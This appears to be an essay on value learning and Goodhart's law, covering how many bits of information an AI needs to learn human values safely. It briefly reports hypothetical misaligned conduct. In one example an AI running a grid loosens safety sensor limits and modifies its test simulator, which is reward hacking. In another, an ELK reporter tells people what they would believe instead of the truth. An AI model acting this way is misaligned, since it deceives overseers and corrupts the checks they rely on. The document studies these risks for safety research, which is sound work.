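| Perfectly anti-rational, reversed fitted reward | To avoid whatever he in fact does | Always picks the worst action | Get him to do anything else |
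| Reasonable pair with both signs reversed | Bad food, and bad health even more | Makes the reasonable planner's choices for the opposite reward | Make him ill |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the middle three pairs degenerate. The fitted reward gives one point to whatever the man would do in each situation and nothing to any other action, so a perfectly rational planner reproduces his behaviour. A planner that seeks the lowest score behaves the same way if the sign of the reward is reversed. The man's remark about stopping at two does not rule out any of these pairs, because talking is also behaviour. If he is perfectly rational, he wanted a third helping and then wanted to say that he regretted it.

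### What simplicity can and cannot rule out

The obvious remedy is to prefer the shortest pair that fits, as the universal prior does. Any program for π becomes a program for a degenerate pair with the addition of a short wrapper, such as "ignore the reward and return this action". Any compatible pair also yields π with one more instruction, "apply the planner to the reward". So for small constants a and b,

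K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + a ≤ K(reasonable pair) + a + b

The reasonable pair can therefore be at most a + b bits shorter than a degenerate one. If the wrapper and the extra instruction together take a hundred characters, a + b is about 800 bits, however long the description of the man is. The proof requires a programming language in which these operations are short, as they are in ordinary ones.

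Other measures of simplicity fail too. Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting running time as well as length still leaves the indifferent pair among the simplest. The other two degenerate pairs also remain if the planner can read the reward's program. Limiting the length of only the planner or only the reward doesn't help, because each degenerate pair puts nearly all of its information in one of them. Requiring the two to have similar lengths excludes all three pairs but allows mixtures, such as one that treats a person as perfectly rational on weekdays and indifferent at weekends.

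This does not prove that a learner would choose a degenerate pair. The universal prior turns an 800-bit difference in length into a factor of 2⁸⁰⁰ in probability, even when the descriptions are a billion bits long. If the shortest program for the man's behaviour computes it from the reasonable pair, that pair could start out far more probable than any wrapper built around it. But if the reasonable pair is a few thousand bits longer than the shortest program for the behaviour, the degenerate pairs start out overwhelmingly more probable. No later observation can correct the learner, since all the pairs predict the same actions.

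The pair with both signs reversed is harder to exclude, because it differs from the reasonable pair only by two minus signs. Which of the two is shorter may depend on an arbitrary choice of notation. A program could equally well represent eating as raising a satisfaction score or lowering a hunger score, but an AI that tried to raise the hunger score would starve the man.

### Is the reasonable pair longer?

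Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is, but they offer this as a conjecture, not a theorem. Their main reason is that the reasonable pair determines more than behaviour. It also determines how far each action falls short of what the man's values recommend. If B is the full record of those shortfalls, then roughly

K(reasonable pair) ≥ K(π) + K(B given π)

In the degenerate pairs, B is trivial because the man either never makes a mistake or always makes the worst one. A reasonable B is much more detailed. In anchoring experiments, for example, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. B has to specify the size of that bias for each product and person. For the man who overeats, it has to specify whether the second helping is already a mistake and whether the third is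 still a mistake at a wedding.

Armstrong and Mindermann add that B depends partly on who is judging. In one study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same conduct. In another, people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. They also point out that philosophers and economists have long failed to find a simple rule for inferring values from behaviour. That failure is weak evidence, since nobody has searched systematically for the shortest program.

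A critic can accept these details about bias and still reject the conjecture, because a pair may be very complicated and yet be the shortest way to generate equally complicated behaviour. Specifying B would then take few bits beyond those needed for π. Physics has degenerate pairs too, such as an empty initial state with a "law" that lists every later event, but few people conclude from them that simplicity is useless for finding the laws of nature. The comparison is imperfect, because predicting events corresponds to finding π, and splitting π into a planner and a reward is a further step. But physicists take a similar step when they separate laws from initial conditions to work out what would have happened in other circumstances.

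The objection shows that the conjecture is unproved. But simplicity would work as a method only if the shortest program for a person had separate parts for wanting and planning, divided roughly as people divide them. There is no evident reason why evolution would have produced brains like that. The program is more likely to have many interacting parts, and somebody would have to decide which of them an AI should serve and which it should improve on.

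### Adding assumptions and counting their bits

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about the reward or the planner that observation cannot provide. These assumptions must supply K(reasonable pair given π) bits, and more records of the same behaviour do not reduce that number.

Crude assumptions require little information. In the discussion of Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, one reader described picking up a knife that morning and making a sandwich instead of stabbing himself. Assuming that he wanted the sandwich is enough to discard the reversed and flat rewards. Armstrong replied that rejecting any particular reward takes at most one bit, but that many wrong rewards are simpler than the right one, and adding examples until only the right one is left would amount to "hand-crafting" it. The reader objected that each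 example discards many bad rewards at once. This is true, but by the counting argument from the previous section, if the assumptions must supply 10,000 bits, people need to classify at least 10,000 cases as "wanted" or "mistake".

A general rule may be much shorter than a list of cases. *Normative assumptions need not be complex* describes a rule that scans an agent's program for one part that scores histories and another that uses those scores to choose actions. If the rule finds both, it returns the scoring part as the reward. The rule stays the same length however long the reward is, just as a search command can be shorter than the file it finds. It works only on programs with a clear layout, and for a human brain it would return the flat reward. Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a more general formula for inferring an agent's utility function, which a later section covers.

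Such a rule can distinguish values that behaviour alone cannot, because it uses information about the agent's internal workings. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet instead of folding. She may want his money, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and in this hand the two rewards are exact opposites. If her program estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are good, she wants the money. If it calls because Bob's confident manner suggests she will probably lose, she wants to please him. Interpreting her program this way requires knowing which variable represents the cards, and we have no such labels for the variables in a brain.

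Armstrong's *Preferences and biases, the information argument* suggests a very short assumption for an AI that already understands human concepts: read a collection of psychology research and treat it as roughly true. A reader asked whether this would yield the right assumptions, and the reply was that it would not, though it might come closer than other approaches.

Most existing methods assume that people choose better actions more often than worse ones and otherwise err at random. This assumption takes few bits to state, but it gives the wrong result for the man who overeats, because the learner becomes more confident that he wants a third helping each evening he takes one. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the assumption for a person who starts out unskilled and improves. It proves guarantees for some methods and shows that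 guarantees are impossible in other cases. This approach would help if the man ate less as he learned about nutrition, but not if he never changed.

Better assumptions about human error carry the risk that an AI will override people's own judgement. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) reports that allowing for raters' biases improved reward learning even when the method detected those biases imperfectly, but warns of paternalism when a language model overrules what people explicitly said. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an AI that best served an irrational person's reward would take control away from that person, because the person's own choices would score worse than the AI's. Preventing this takes further assumptions about how much people value making their own decisions.

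### Asking about outcomes

Another way to avoid inferring values from actions is to ask people which outcomes they prefer. The man could say whether he would rather be someone who stops at two helpings. His answer would not depend on his self-control at dinner, and the assumption "believe what he says" takes very few bits to specify.

Answering a question about values is also an action, so the learner still needs a planner, meaning a model of how a person's values lead to actions, to interpret the answer. Armstrong and Mindermann mention that the order of questions can change how people assess their own values. People may also answer politely or guess, so the learner needs a model of when to believe them. The questions that matter most for a powerful AI also concern futures that nobody has experienced.

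People may also misunderstand the outcome in front of them. In a standard example, an AI guards a diamond, and people train a second program, the reporter, to answer whether the diamond is safe, using only cases where they know the truth. The reporter could learn to answer from the AI's internal information about the diamond, or to predict what a person watching the camera would believe. Either method gets every training question right, but the two give different answers once a thief has fooled the camera.

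More comparisons of the same kind cannot distinguish these two reporters, and a preference for simplicity may favour the wrong one. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe cases where simulating the person is much simpler and faster than reporting the truth. Some entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers were harder to predict, or responded more to changes in the AI's internal state. A simulator can do both by using that internal state as a source of random numbers. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, treat this as a general problem of honesty that arises whenever people ask about something they cannot observe.

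### Predicting considered judgements

A more modest aim is to predict what people would say after learning the facts and thinking carefully. The AI would no longer need to separate a planner from a reward, and the mistake bounds would apply directly to the judgements that matter.

But someone has to define "considered", including how long the man should think and whether he should decide before or after dinner. If people change their minds after hearing an argument, the result may also depend on which arguments they hear and in what order. A definition that settles all this is a normative assumption, though it may be a short one. Considered judgements are also scarce. If each takes an hour, a person working 2,000 hours a year can provide 2,000 yes-or-no verdicts, which carry at most 2,000 bits. The AI would have to infer most considered judgements from hastier answers, so it would need to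 know how the two differ.

An AI that predicts human judgements is also limited by the quality of those judgements. A forum debate on imitation and value learning used the example of an AI trained on the games of the Go champion Lee Sedol. If it imitated him perfectly, it would lose to AlphaZero, a program that trained by playing against itself. An AI that inferred that the aim was to win, and pursued it, could surpass him. But the aim of Go is easy to write down, so nobody needs to infer it from his games.

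The shortest explanation of human data is not necessarily wiser than the humans who produced it. Suppose the data come from a policy π, and the learner finds a shorter policy π′ that also fits them. If the two policies always agree, the AI is no better than the people it learned from. If they differ in new situations, π′ has lost something that was in π, and we can't assume it was a mistake just because π′ is shorter. A shorter account of a person might leave out his weakness for dessert, or his rarely expressed concern for a brother he no longer sees. Christiano calls the model of people's mistakes "the main affair", because it determines which parts of their behaviour an AI should keep. He doubts that it would be any easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour.

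### Telling an error from a preference

People routinely separate errors from preferences, even as toddlers. MIT CSAIL's *Building machines that better understand human goals* describes an experiment by Warneken and Tomasello in which an 18-month-old watches a man carry books to a closed cabinet and bang them against its door. The toddler walks over and opens the cabinet. The toddler assumes that the man has failed at something, although a perfectly rational man who wanted to bang books against a door would have behaved the same way.

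Some errors show up as a pattern of choices. Suppose someone trades an apple and a coin for a banana, the banana for a cherry, and the cherry for an apple. They end up where they started, minus the coin. This looks like a mistake only if we assume they wanted the coin and did not enjoy trading for its own sake. Regret can also be a useful sign of a mistake, although a person may express it out of politeness.

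Simplicity can favour an interpretation that many people would dispute. For example, someone might talk about helping the poor but give little, and give it publicly to ineffective charities. If they really care about the poor, each of these facts needs a separate explanation, whereas a desire to look generous explains them all. Some people would accept the simpler explanation, but others would think the person is sincere but selfish or careless about money.

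The toddler is evidence that the distinction has a fairly short description. Evolution's contribution to this ability must fit within the brain's inborn design, which contains at most 10 million bits by Worden's disputed estimate. But the toddler has also had 18 months of experience, and understands the man partly by having a similar brain and body. A machine would need substitutes for that experience and similarity. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the ability to social skills, which feel simple to us but are very hard to program. Where people disagree, as they do about the public donor, there may be no fact for a learner to discover, in which case the specification would have to include somebody's decision.

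## Deciding how exact the values must be before an AI optimises them

If an AI has learned people's values almost perfectly, whether the remaining error matters depends on how the AI uses what it has learned. An AI that only predicts people's judgements can be wrong once in a million cases and do almost no harm, but one that searches for the plan its model of human values rates highest may find the one bad case every time.

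### Why accurate prediction does not guarantee good choices

The mistake bounds count errors on cases that somebody shows the learner, but an optimiser picks its own cases. Suppose a model of human values is right about all but one in a million plans, and rates those exceptions as superb when they are terrible. An AI that picks plans at random will pick one of these about once in a million tries. An AI that searches a billion plans for the highest-rated one will have about a thousand of them among its candidates, and it will choose one if the model rates them above all the good plans. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* points out that optimising against a learned reward in effect changes the distribution of cases, so accuracy on the old cases is a poor guide to accuracy on the new ones. *Detect Goodhart and shut down* compares the problem to overfitting, where a model finds an odd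 solution that fits its training data but fails elsewhere.

Selecting the highest-scoring action can favour errors even when they are less lopsided than this. *AISC team report*, written by a group at AI Safety Camp in 2023, considers a score equal to an action's true value plus a random error that averages zero. The score is right on average for any action named in advance, but too high on average for the action with the highest score, because a large positive error can put an action at the top. In one of the report's examples, the size of the error varies widely between actions, so the actions with extreme scores are mostly those with large errors. Their expected true value is close to that of an average action, and actions with moderately high scores are better choices.

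We can calculate how much more accurate a model must be when an AI uses it to select plans. Suppose the AI chooses at random from the fraction q of plans that its model rates highest. Any given plan is then at most 1/q times as likely to be chosen as it would be without this selection, so the chance of choosing a misjudged plan is at most the model's error rate divided by q. If q is one in a thousand and that chance must stay below 1%, the error rate must be below one in 100,000. Under the Occam bound, the number of examples a learner needs is inversely proportional to its error rate, so for K = 10⁷ the requirement rises from 693 million examples to 693 billion. The requirement grows without limit as q approaches zero, so no finite number of examples can give this guarantee for an AI that always takes the top-rated plan out of an unlimited number.

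The bounds also count all mistakes equally, however much harm each one does. When an AI gives a bad answer, a person can correct it and the AI can learn from the correction. But if the AI acts on its mistake and the result is irreversible, a correction can't undo the harm.

### How much weight the true values need

An AI could hedge by keeping many candidate objectives, weighting each by its probability, and maximising the weighted average. Demski argues in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* that the true objective needs more than half the weight to guarantee that it affects what the AI chooses. Suppose the true objective has a weight of 0.4, its rivals share the other 0.6, and every objective scores outcomes from 0 to 1. The AI would then prefer an outcome that scores 0 on the true objective and 1 on all the others, which averages 0.6, to an outcome with the opposite scores, which averages 0.4.

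With a weight w above one half, the true objective does have a guarantee. If some available outcome is perfect by the true objective, that outcome averages at least w. The rivals can contribute at most 1 − w to the average of any other outcome, so whatever the AI chooses must score at least

2 − 1/w

on the true objective. The guaranteed score is 0 at a weight of one half, 0.5 at two thirds and 0.99 at 99%.

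This threshold adds little to the number of bits that people must supply. Under the universal prior, the true objective starts with a weight of about 2⁻ᴷ, and it takes about K bits of evidence to raise that to one half. Going from one half to 99% takes fewer than seven more. But the evidence has to favour the true objective over its rivals. Evidence that fits two objectives equally well doesn't change their relative weights, so watching the man who overeats for longer would not lower the weights of the reversed and flat rewards relative to the true objective.

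Demski's threshold describes the worst case. Demski notes that rival objectives usually get a high weight because they agree with people's intuitions or predict their behaviour, so they should overlap a good deal with the true objective. But an AI that is unsure between two objectives may have no reason to compromise. In an example from the discussion, an AI gives even odds to paperclips and staples. It could make an object that serves as both, but if that object takes more than twice the resources of whichever single product takes fewer, the AI will do better on average by making only that product.

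Armstrong replied that the AI would sacrifice the true objective in this way only if that objective is roughly linear in resources, so that twice the resources bring twice the value. If value instead falls steeply when some key variable runs low, the losses will probably be limited. Suppose an AI divides its resources between the true objective, with a weight of 0.4, and a single rival, with a weight of 0.6. If both objectives are linear, the rival gets everything. If each objective's score is the logarithm of its share, the true objective gets 40%. Neither share drops to zero, because that objective's score would fall without limit. Armstrong suggests modelling human values as a smooth version of the minimum of many features, so that plenty of one cannot make up for a lack of another. This fragility makes leaving out a feature disastrous, but it also makes an AI careful with every feature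 that its candidate objectives include.

The reply helps only after evidence has given the true objective a substantial weight. In the logarithmic example, each objective's share of resources equals its weight, so an objective with weight 2⁻ᴷ gets almost nothing. If scores run from 0 to 1, even losing the true objective completely lowers the average by no more than its weight. Somebody also has to tell the AI that the losses are steep, which also takes bits. Armstrong accepts that Goodhart's law can't be beaten without including such information, and is unsure whether the problem can be completely solved.

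*AISC team report* traces the difficulty to the AI's beliefs about its own errors. An AI with ideal beliefs would expect high scores to be partly luck and discount them correctly, so maximising expected value would be its best strategy. A real AI can only estimate those beliefs, so when it maximises expected value it is again optimising a proxy. In the group's toy example, scores track true value closely for safe actions and hardly at all for unsafe ones. An AI that knows which actions are unsafe can avoid them, but one that trusts all scores equally tends to choose unsafe actions with extreme scores. The group doubts that adding beliefs about those beliefs would help, because Goodhart's law would apply to them too.

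### Whether most of the bits are detail

*Kolomogorov complexity of human values* argues that the parts of human values are unlikely to be equally vital, unlike the digits of a telephone number, where getting nine out of ten right is useless. It puts the length of a full description at between 100 million and a trillion digits, most of which would cover secondary material and corner cases. Similarly, many systems on an airliner can cause a crash, but the seats, galley and toilets generally cannot. A bad parent who wrote a book on parenting might get 90% of its sentences right, and a short list of obvious mistakes would usually cover the rest. The paper suggests that at some level of accuracy between 99% and 99.99%, the difference is only between good parents and perfect ones. Every part would be equally vital only through a huge coincidence or a design in which everything depends on everything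 else, and evolved systems tend to avoid such designs because they break easily.

The percentage of correct bits matters less than which bits are wrong. The essay gives the example of a doctor who has memorised 99.99% of a medical textbook but believes that large doses of strychnine cure the common cold. If one in a thousand of the 800 million bits estimated for twenty manuals is essential, there are 800,000 essential bits. Getting 99.9% of all the bits right, with the errors falling at random, would still leave about 800 essential bits wrong. People could check the essential bits far more thoroughly than the whole 800 million, but they would first have to know which bits are essential.

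Tolerating a few scattered errors hardly shortens a description. Allowing one wrong toss in ten cuts the description of 10,000 coin tosses from 10,000 bits to about 5,300, but allowing one in a thousand removes only about 114 bits, or 1.1%. The large reductions come from leaving out whole areas of detail.

The essay's optimism also depends on the fundamentals being right, on the AI continuing to try to understand people better, and on it not pushing society far outside anything previously observed while its model of human values is still rough. According to the essay, a high proportion of the details are essential in engineering close to a physical limit and in contests with an intelligent opponent. Hard optimisation resembles both, because it drives plans to extremes and finds whatever errors raise the score. A description of human values that is good enough for a cautious AI may therefore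 fail when another AI maximises it.

### When one wrong state is enough

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) asks how strict a test of an AI's values would have to be. In its model, f is the value people place on each state of the world, and g is the value function the AI acquires in training. The developers cannot make g equal to f, but they can guarantee that g passes some test of similarity to f. The AI then optimises the world for g with ever greater power, until almost all the probability is on states where g is near its maximum. Cross and colleagues call g catastrophic if this drives human value to its lowest possible level, whatever the starting point or method of optimisation.

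They begin with a world that has finitely many states, each with a value from 0 to 1, and a test that allows people's values, f, and the AI's values, g, to differ on at most a fraction β of the states. A catastrophic g can pass if β is large enough to allow one wrong state, provided that people do not rate every state the same and rate none as perfect. To prove this, they construct g by copying f and changing the worst state's score to 1. In their example, a railway junction with two switches has four settings. People rate three of them at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and rate the fourth, which makes two trains collide, at 0. An AI that agrees about the first three but rates the fourth at 1 will cause the collision. With twenty switches there are more than a million settings, and an AI with the same flaw would agree with people on over 99.9999% of them.

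A second theorem covers people who rate some states as perfect and use at least three different ratings. For them, a catastrophic g must misjudge every perfect state and a bad one. If 1% of states are perfect, a test that allows disagreement on at most 1% of states therefore excludes total catastrophe. But an AI could still pass this test if it rated one disaster as perfect, along with all the states that really are. It would have no preference between them and could choose the disaster.

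In a continuous world, no test of this kind is strict enough. The functions f and g vary smoothly between 0 and 1, and the developers sample states at random to check that g rarely differs from f by more than a small tolerance. Cross and colleagues prove that for every f, every tolerance and every permitted failure rate above zero, some catastrophic g passes. They build this g by adding a spike to f at the worst state and making other adjustments so that the spike is the highest point. A thinner spike is less likely to contain a sampled state, so the spike can always be made thin enough to pass.

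Their last model gives the AI a complete list of the attributes that people care about. Like people, the AI always prefers more of each attribute, but it may trade them off differently. A restaurant's AI might value both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, yet weigh them so that it maximises meals and sacrifices satisfaction completely. Suppose the attainable combinations of attributes are bounded, and consider those where no attribute can rise without another falling. Such an AI can push human value down to a given level if and only if people rate one of those combinations at or below that level. Listing every attribute is therefore not enough, although it does rule out pure waste.

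These theorems show that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and call the spiked function "not particularly natural". In the finite case, describing it takes perhaps a few hundred bits more than describing f, however large the world is, because it only adds the instruction "use f, but give the highest score to the state f rates lowest". A preference for simplicity does not rule out such a function, but the extra bits make it far less probable than f under the universal prior. A learner that had found f would be unlikely to switch to it. Errors that raters make regularly, such as preferring fluent falsehoods, are a more realistic danger, because more feedback of the same kind does not correct them.

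### A minimum number of bits for a safe objective

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, calculate how much information about human values a safe objective must contain. They consider a very capable AI that knows its environment and fully optimises a proxy reward, which depends only on outcomes. Their theorem uses these quantities:

- The safety threshold is the average true reward below which they call the AI's performance catastrophic.
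- The baseline is roughly the average true reward when the AI optimises an objective that contains no information about human values. To be exact, it is this average plus half a standard deviation.
- The attainability of an outcome is the probability that the AI can bring it about if it tries, averaged over the environments it might find itself in.
- The information in the proxy is the number of bits it contains about the true reward. A designer who sends the AI a message of fixed length needs at least that many bits.

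The threshold must be no higher than what the best uninformed behaviour would achieve. Marklund and colleagues illustrate uninformed behaviour with an untrained humanoid robot, which falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. In their model, catastrophe comes from competence. A superintelligent robot with a random objective, for example, would rearrange the world to suit that objective.

The theorem gives a lower limit on the information in any proxy that meets the threshold:

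bits ≥ D(threshold, baseline) / highest attainability of any outcome

Here D(a, b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)). This is the relative entropy between a coin that lands heads with probability a and one that lands heads with probability b, as in the proof of Solomonoff's bound but now in bits.

For a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.01, D is 0.5 × log₂ 50 + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99). This is 2.82 − 0.49, or 2.33 bits. If no outcome has an attainability above one in a million, the proxy must contain at least 2.33 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes. A rater who is right 73% of the time would need about 15 million comparisons to supply that much.

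Marklund and colleagues explain the result with a toy problem, which fits these numbers as follows.

1. Each outcome is safe with probability 0.01, independently of the others. A safe outcome has a reward of 1 and an unsafe one has a reward of 0.
2. Each outcome also gets a random label from one to a million. The environment picks one label, and the AI can attain only the outcomes that carry it.
3. The AI sees which label the environment has picked and chooses the outcome on that label's list with the highest proxy reward. The designer wrote the proxy without knowing the label, so every list needs its own good choice at the top.
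4. If the proxy contains no information, the top outcome on a list is safe 1% of the time. Raising this to 50% takes at least 2.33 bits.
5. The lists have nothing in common, so the bits for a million lists add up. The designer cannot save any by doing well on some lists and badly on others, because the curve of D against the success rate bends upward.

The designer is in effect writing a contingency plan. Knowing a safe outcome doesn't help if the AI cannot reach it, so the plan needs about one entry for each circumstance it must cover. The number of circumstances affects the bound far more than the baseline does. Lowering the baseline from 0.01 to one in a million raises the bound only to 9 million bits, but lowering the attainability to one in a billion raises it to 2.3 billion bits.

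Marklund and colleagues argue that for real systems the total would be prohibitive. They describe an AI that maintains an energy grid's software and is rewarded for few outages and for passing tests in a simulator. It loosens the sensor limits that trigger protective shutdowns, which reduces outages for a while, and it modifies the simulator. Designers could correct either fault after finding it, but there are too many possible faults to exclude in advance. An outcome here is the whole future record of the system, which might take terabytes to write down, and the plan might need millions or billions of such records. But the number of bits the theorem requires per entry depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on the length of their records. If only one record in 10¹⁰⁰ were safe, picking one out would take about 332 bits.

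### Do outcomes have independent values?

The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning how people rate one outcome gives no information about how they rate any other. But people's ratings of different outcomes are related. For example, someone who objects to torture on Monday will also object to it on Tuesday.

The assumption also rules out any short description of human values. In the toy problem, the safe-or-unsafe label of each outcome takes about 0.08 bits to record, and there are infinitely many outcomes, so a complete description of the true reward would be infinitely long. If human values had a description of 28,000 bits, like the fifty weighted goods, the designer could send all of it and give the AI the exact true reward, so the minimum of 2.3 million bits would not apply. The theorem therefore shows how much a designer would have to send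 if a complete description of human values were infinitely long, but it is not evidence that human values are complex.

Two further assumptions raise the number. The first is that the set of outcomes the AI can bring about gives no information about what people value. In practice it gives some, because a world much like today's but with less disease is easier to reach than most arrangements of matter, and people would prefer it to most of them. The second is that the designer sends the objective once, before the AI learns about its environment. If the AI in the toy problem could report the label before acting, the designer would only have to pick a safe outcome from one list, which takes about seven bits. Marklund and colleagues recommend this kind of continual updating. It works only if people can recognise a safe outcome from its description and the AI waits for their answer.

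Marklund and colleagues also prove a version of the bound that allows some generalisation, in which outcomes in the same group have the same reward and different groups have independent rewards. The formula is the same, except that it uses the attainability of a whole group, meaning the chance that the AI can reach at least one outcome in it. They expect this to help little. Their example is a world without randomness where the outcomes in each group are either all attainable or all unattainable. A group is then no easier to reach than any one of its members, so the bound stays at millions of bits.

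That supposition is as extreme as its opposite, independence. If a group contained a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the AI could reach at least one of them with a probability of 63%, and the bound would fall from 2.3 million bits to under four. Real groups must lie between these extremes. "Everyone is alive and well in 2100" covers an enormous number of possible histories, and many obstacles that block one of them leave others open. Marklund and colleagues leave a fuller treatment of generalisation to future work, and until someone provides one, the theorem gives no usable figure for human values.

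### Needing fewer bits by optimising less

An AI that optimises only a little can benefit from very little information. Marklund and colleagues prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law, about an AI that starts with a spread of uninformed policies and is penalised for moving away from it. The optimisation pressure is the weight given to the proxy reward relative to the penalty. However few bits the designer can send, they are enough to specify some proxy that, at some pressure above zero, gives a better average result than the uninformed start.

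The proof constructs a proxy by multiplying the true reward by a tiny factor and adding random noise, so the proxy contains almost no information about human values. Shifting slightly towards the policies this proxy favours still leads to better policies on average, provided only that some of the starting policies are better than others.

The theorem guarantees an improvement of unknown size. For small pressures, the gain is proportional to the pressure, the tiny factor, and how much the starting policies differ in true value, so a proxy with a thousandth of a bit may bring too little benefit to notice. The theorem also gives no way to find the pressure at which more optimisation starts to do harm. A designer would have to find it by experiment, and an experiment that went too far could be an irreversible mistake.

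Developers already limit optimisation by penalising a language model for moving far from its behaviour before reinforcement learning and by stopping training early, as Marklund and colleagues describe. Cross and colleagues favour Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, a design that picks at random from the top fraction of a range of ordinary actions, as in the calculation with q above. If the fraction is 1%, no action becomes more than 100 times as likely as it is in ordinary behaviour. A disaster that ordinary behaviour causes once in a billion actions would then happen at most once in ten million.

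Such an AI is also less useful because it will rarely find a plan that ordinary behaviour would almost never produce, and a cure for a difficult disease may well be such a plan. Even a one-in-ten-million risk per action is no longer small after ten million actions. Demski likes that quantilizers allow harder optimisation as knowledge of the objective improves, but suspects that only perfect accuracy would justify unlimited optimisation.

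### Many objectives and many people

The calculations so far involve one designer with one set of values. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, counts the communication that a group of people and AIs needs in order to agree about many objectives. There are N members and M objectives, and the members start with different information. They exchange messages until, for every objective, any two members' estimates very probably differ by no more than ε. Nayebi's lower bound is that, for some objectives and starting beliefs, every method of communicating takes a number of bits on the order of

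M × N² × log₂(1/ε)

The members in this model are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power, so better reasoning cannot reduce the number.

In the proof, which Nayebi also gave in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), each member holds a private whole number, and the objective is proportional to the sum of all the numbers. For two members to agree on the sum to within ε, one must send the other about log₂(1/ε) bits about its number. Nayebi multiplies this by the number of pairs and the number of objectives. For 1,000 members, 1,000 objectives, an ε of 0.01 and 95% reliability, the total is about 2.8 billion bits.

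The proof does not establish the N² in this formula, because it adds up the bits for each pair as if no message could serve two pairs at once. In the example with private numbers, the members could instead pass a running total along a line, each adding its number and rounding the result, and then pass the final total back. With 1,000 members, 26 bits per message are enough for the required precision, so one objective takes about 52,000 bits and 1,000 objectives take about 52 million. This is about a fiftieth of the proof's minimum for the same example. The N² may still be right for other, harder objectives.

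The bound's dependence on the number of objectives is better supported. If each objective involves separate private information, messages about one don't help with the next. Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable and that people should agree on a short list of values for AI systems to have. But the worst case requires unrelated objectives, and human objectives are usually related. A person who wants honesty from a doctor usually wants it from an accountant too. An AI also doesn't always need people to agree, since it can help two people whose aims differ. So the bound is not an estimate of how much communication human values would actually take.

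In Nayebi's model, reducing ε from 1% to 0.01% adds fewer than seven bits per pair and objective, whereas a learner under the Occam bound needs 100 times as many examples for the same improvement in its error rate. This is because the members in Nayebi's model choose what to send, while the other learner has no control over which examples it receives.

Nayebi also considers members who can learn about each other's beliefs only by drawing random samples from them. If two members disagree only about a rare state, the number of samples they need is roughly one divided by the size of the disagreement, so a disagreement of one part in a billion takes around a billion samples. From this Nayebi infers that "reward hacking is globally inevitable" in large state spaces, and that human oversight should focus on situations where safety is at stake. The advice is better supported than the claim of inevitability,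 because although random sampling misses rare dangers, a person who knows of one can describe it in a sentence of about a hundred bits.

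## Saving bits by using what a language model already knows

A hundred-bit sentence can warn of a rare danger only if its reader knows English and knows something about the world the sentence describes. A language model trained on human text is a reader of this kind. People who build an AI out of such a model do not have to supply K(values) bits. They have to supply K(values given the model), the length of the shortest program that computes human values when it can run the model for free. An inequality connects the two:

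K(values) ≤ K(model) + K(values given the model) + a small constant

It holds because one program could contain both the model and the instructions for using it. K(model) may be tens of billions of bits, but those bits come from text that people wrote for other reasons, so feedback only has to select something the model can already represent.

The mistake bounds shrink in the same way. A learner that weights each program by its length given the model makes at most K(values given the model) mistakes about a rater who never errs and always follows those values. If K(values given the model) were 5,000 bits, the 40,000 comparisons in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, which carry about 6,300 bits, might in principle be enough. If it were ten million bits, people would need to supply text or an enormous number of comparisons. Nobody has measured this quantity for human values, but there are measurements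 for simpler tasks.

### Measuring programs that come with a model

In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) aim to make testable the vague claim that a language model learns almost everything during pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text, and that later training merely makes it use this knowledge. They define the complexity of a task at a given score as the length of the shortest program whose average score over the task's inputs is at least that high. A conditional version lets the program read a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, without counting them toward its length. The claim then becomes that many tasks have a short program only when it can read the weights.

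No program can compute these minimum lengths, for the same reason that no program can compute K. The group therefore built short programs, ran them, and recorded their lengths and scores. The reference machine was the programming language Python with all its public libraries, so a program's length was the size of its script plus any data the script loaded. (Anyone could cheat by hiding the whole program in a library, which the group says it did not do.) It built three kinds of program:

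- A data program contains training examples. The model itself compresses them, because text that a model finds predictable takes few bits to store. When the program runs, it unpacks a batch of examples, trains the model on it, and goes on to the next batch. It then answers the test questions with the trained model.
- An adapter program contains a small set of extra weights that somebody has already trained. It attaches them to the model and starts answering. Each weight takes 16 bits, or fewer in a variant that learns how much precision it needs.
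- A prompt program contains a compressed piece of text, usually a few worked examples and sometimes an explanation of the task. The model reads this text before each question, and its own weights stay as they were.

The models were SmolLM3, with 3 billion weights, and two versions of Olmo3, with 7 billion and 32 billion. On school mathematics, the pretrained models got between 2.6% and 29.6% of the answers right with no help. A program of 4,358 bits raised the largest model to 72.2%. The shortest programs were mostly prompts, and the script for a prompt program takes 3,704 bits, so the prompt in the 4,358-bit program may have needed only about 650. In translation from English to French, a program of 3,992 bits raised the middle model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 22.6 to 34.4.

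High scores required far more bits. The largest model needed about 1.2 million bits to reach 78.4% in mathematics, nearly 300 times as many as for 72.2%, and longer programs hardly raised the score further. SmolLM3 reached its best mathematics score only with a program of about 50 billion bits, roughly the size of the entire model. On instruction following, all three models needed somewhat more than 10⁷ bits, or 1.25 megabytes, to reach their best scores.

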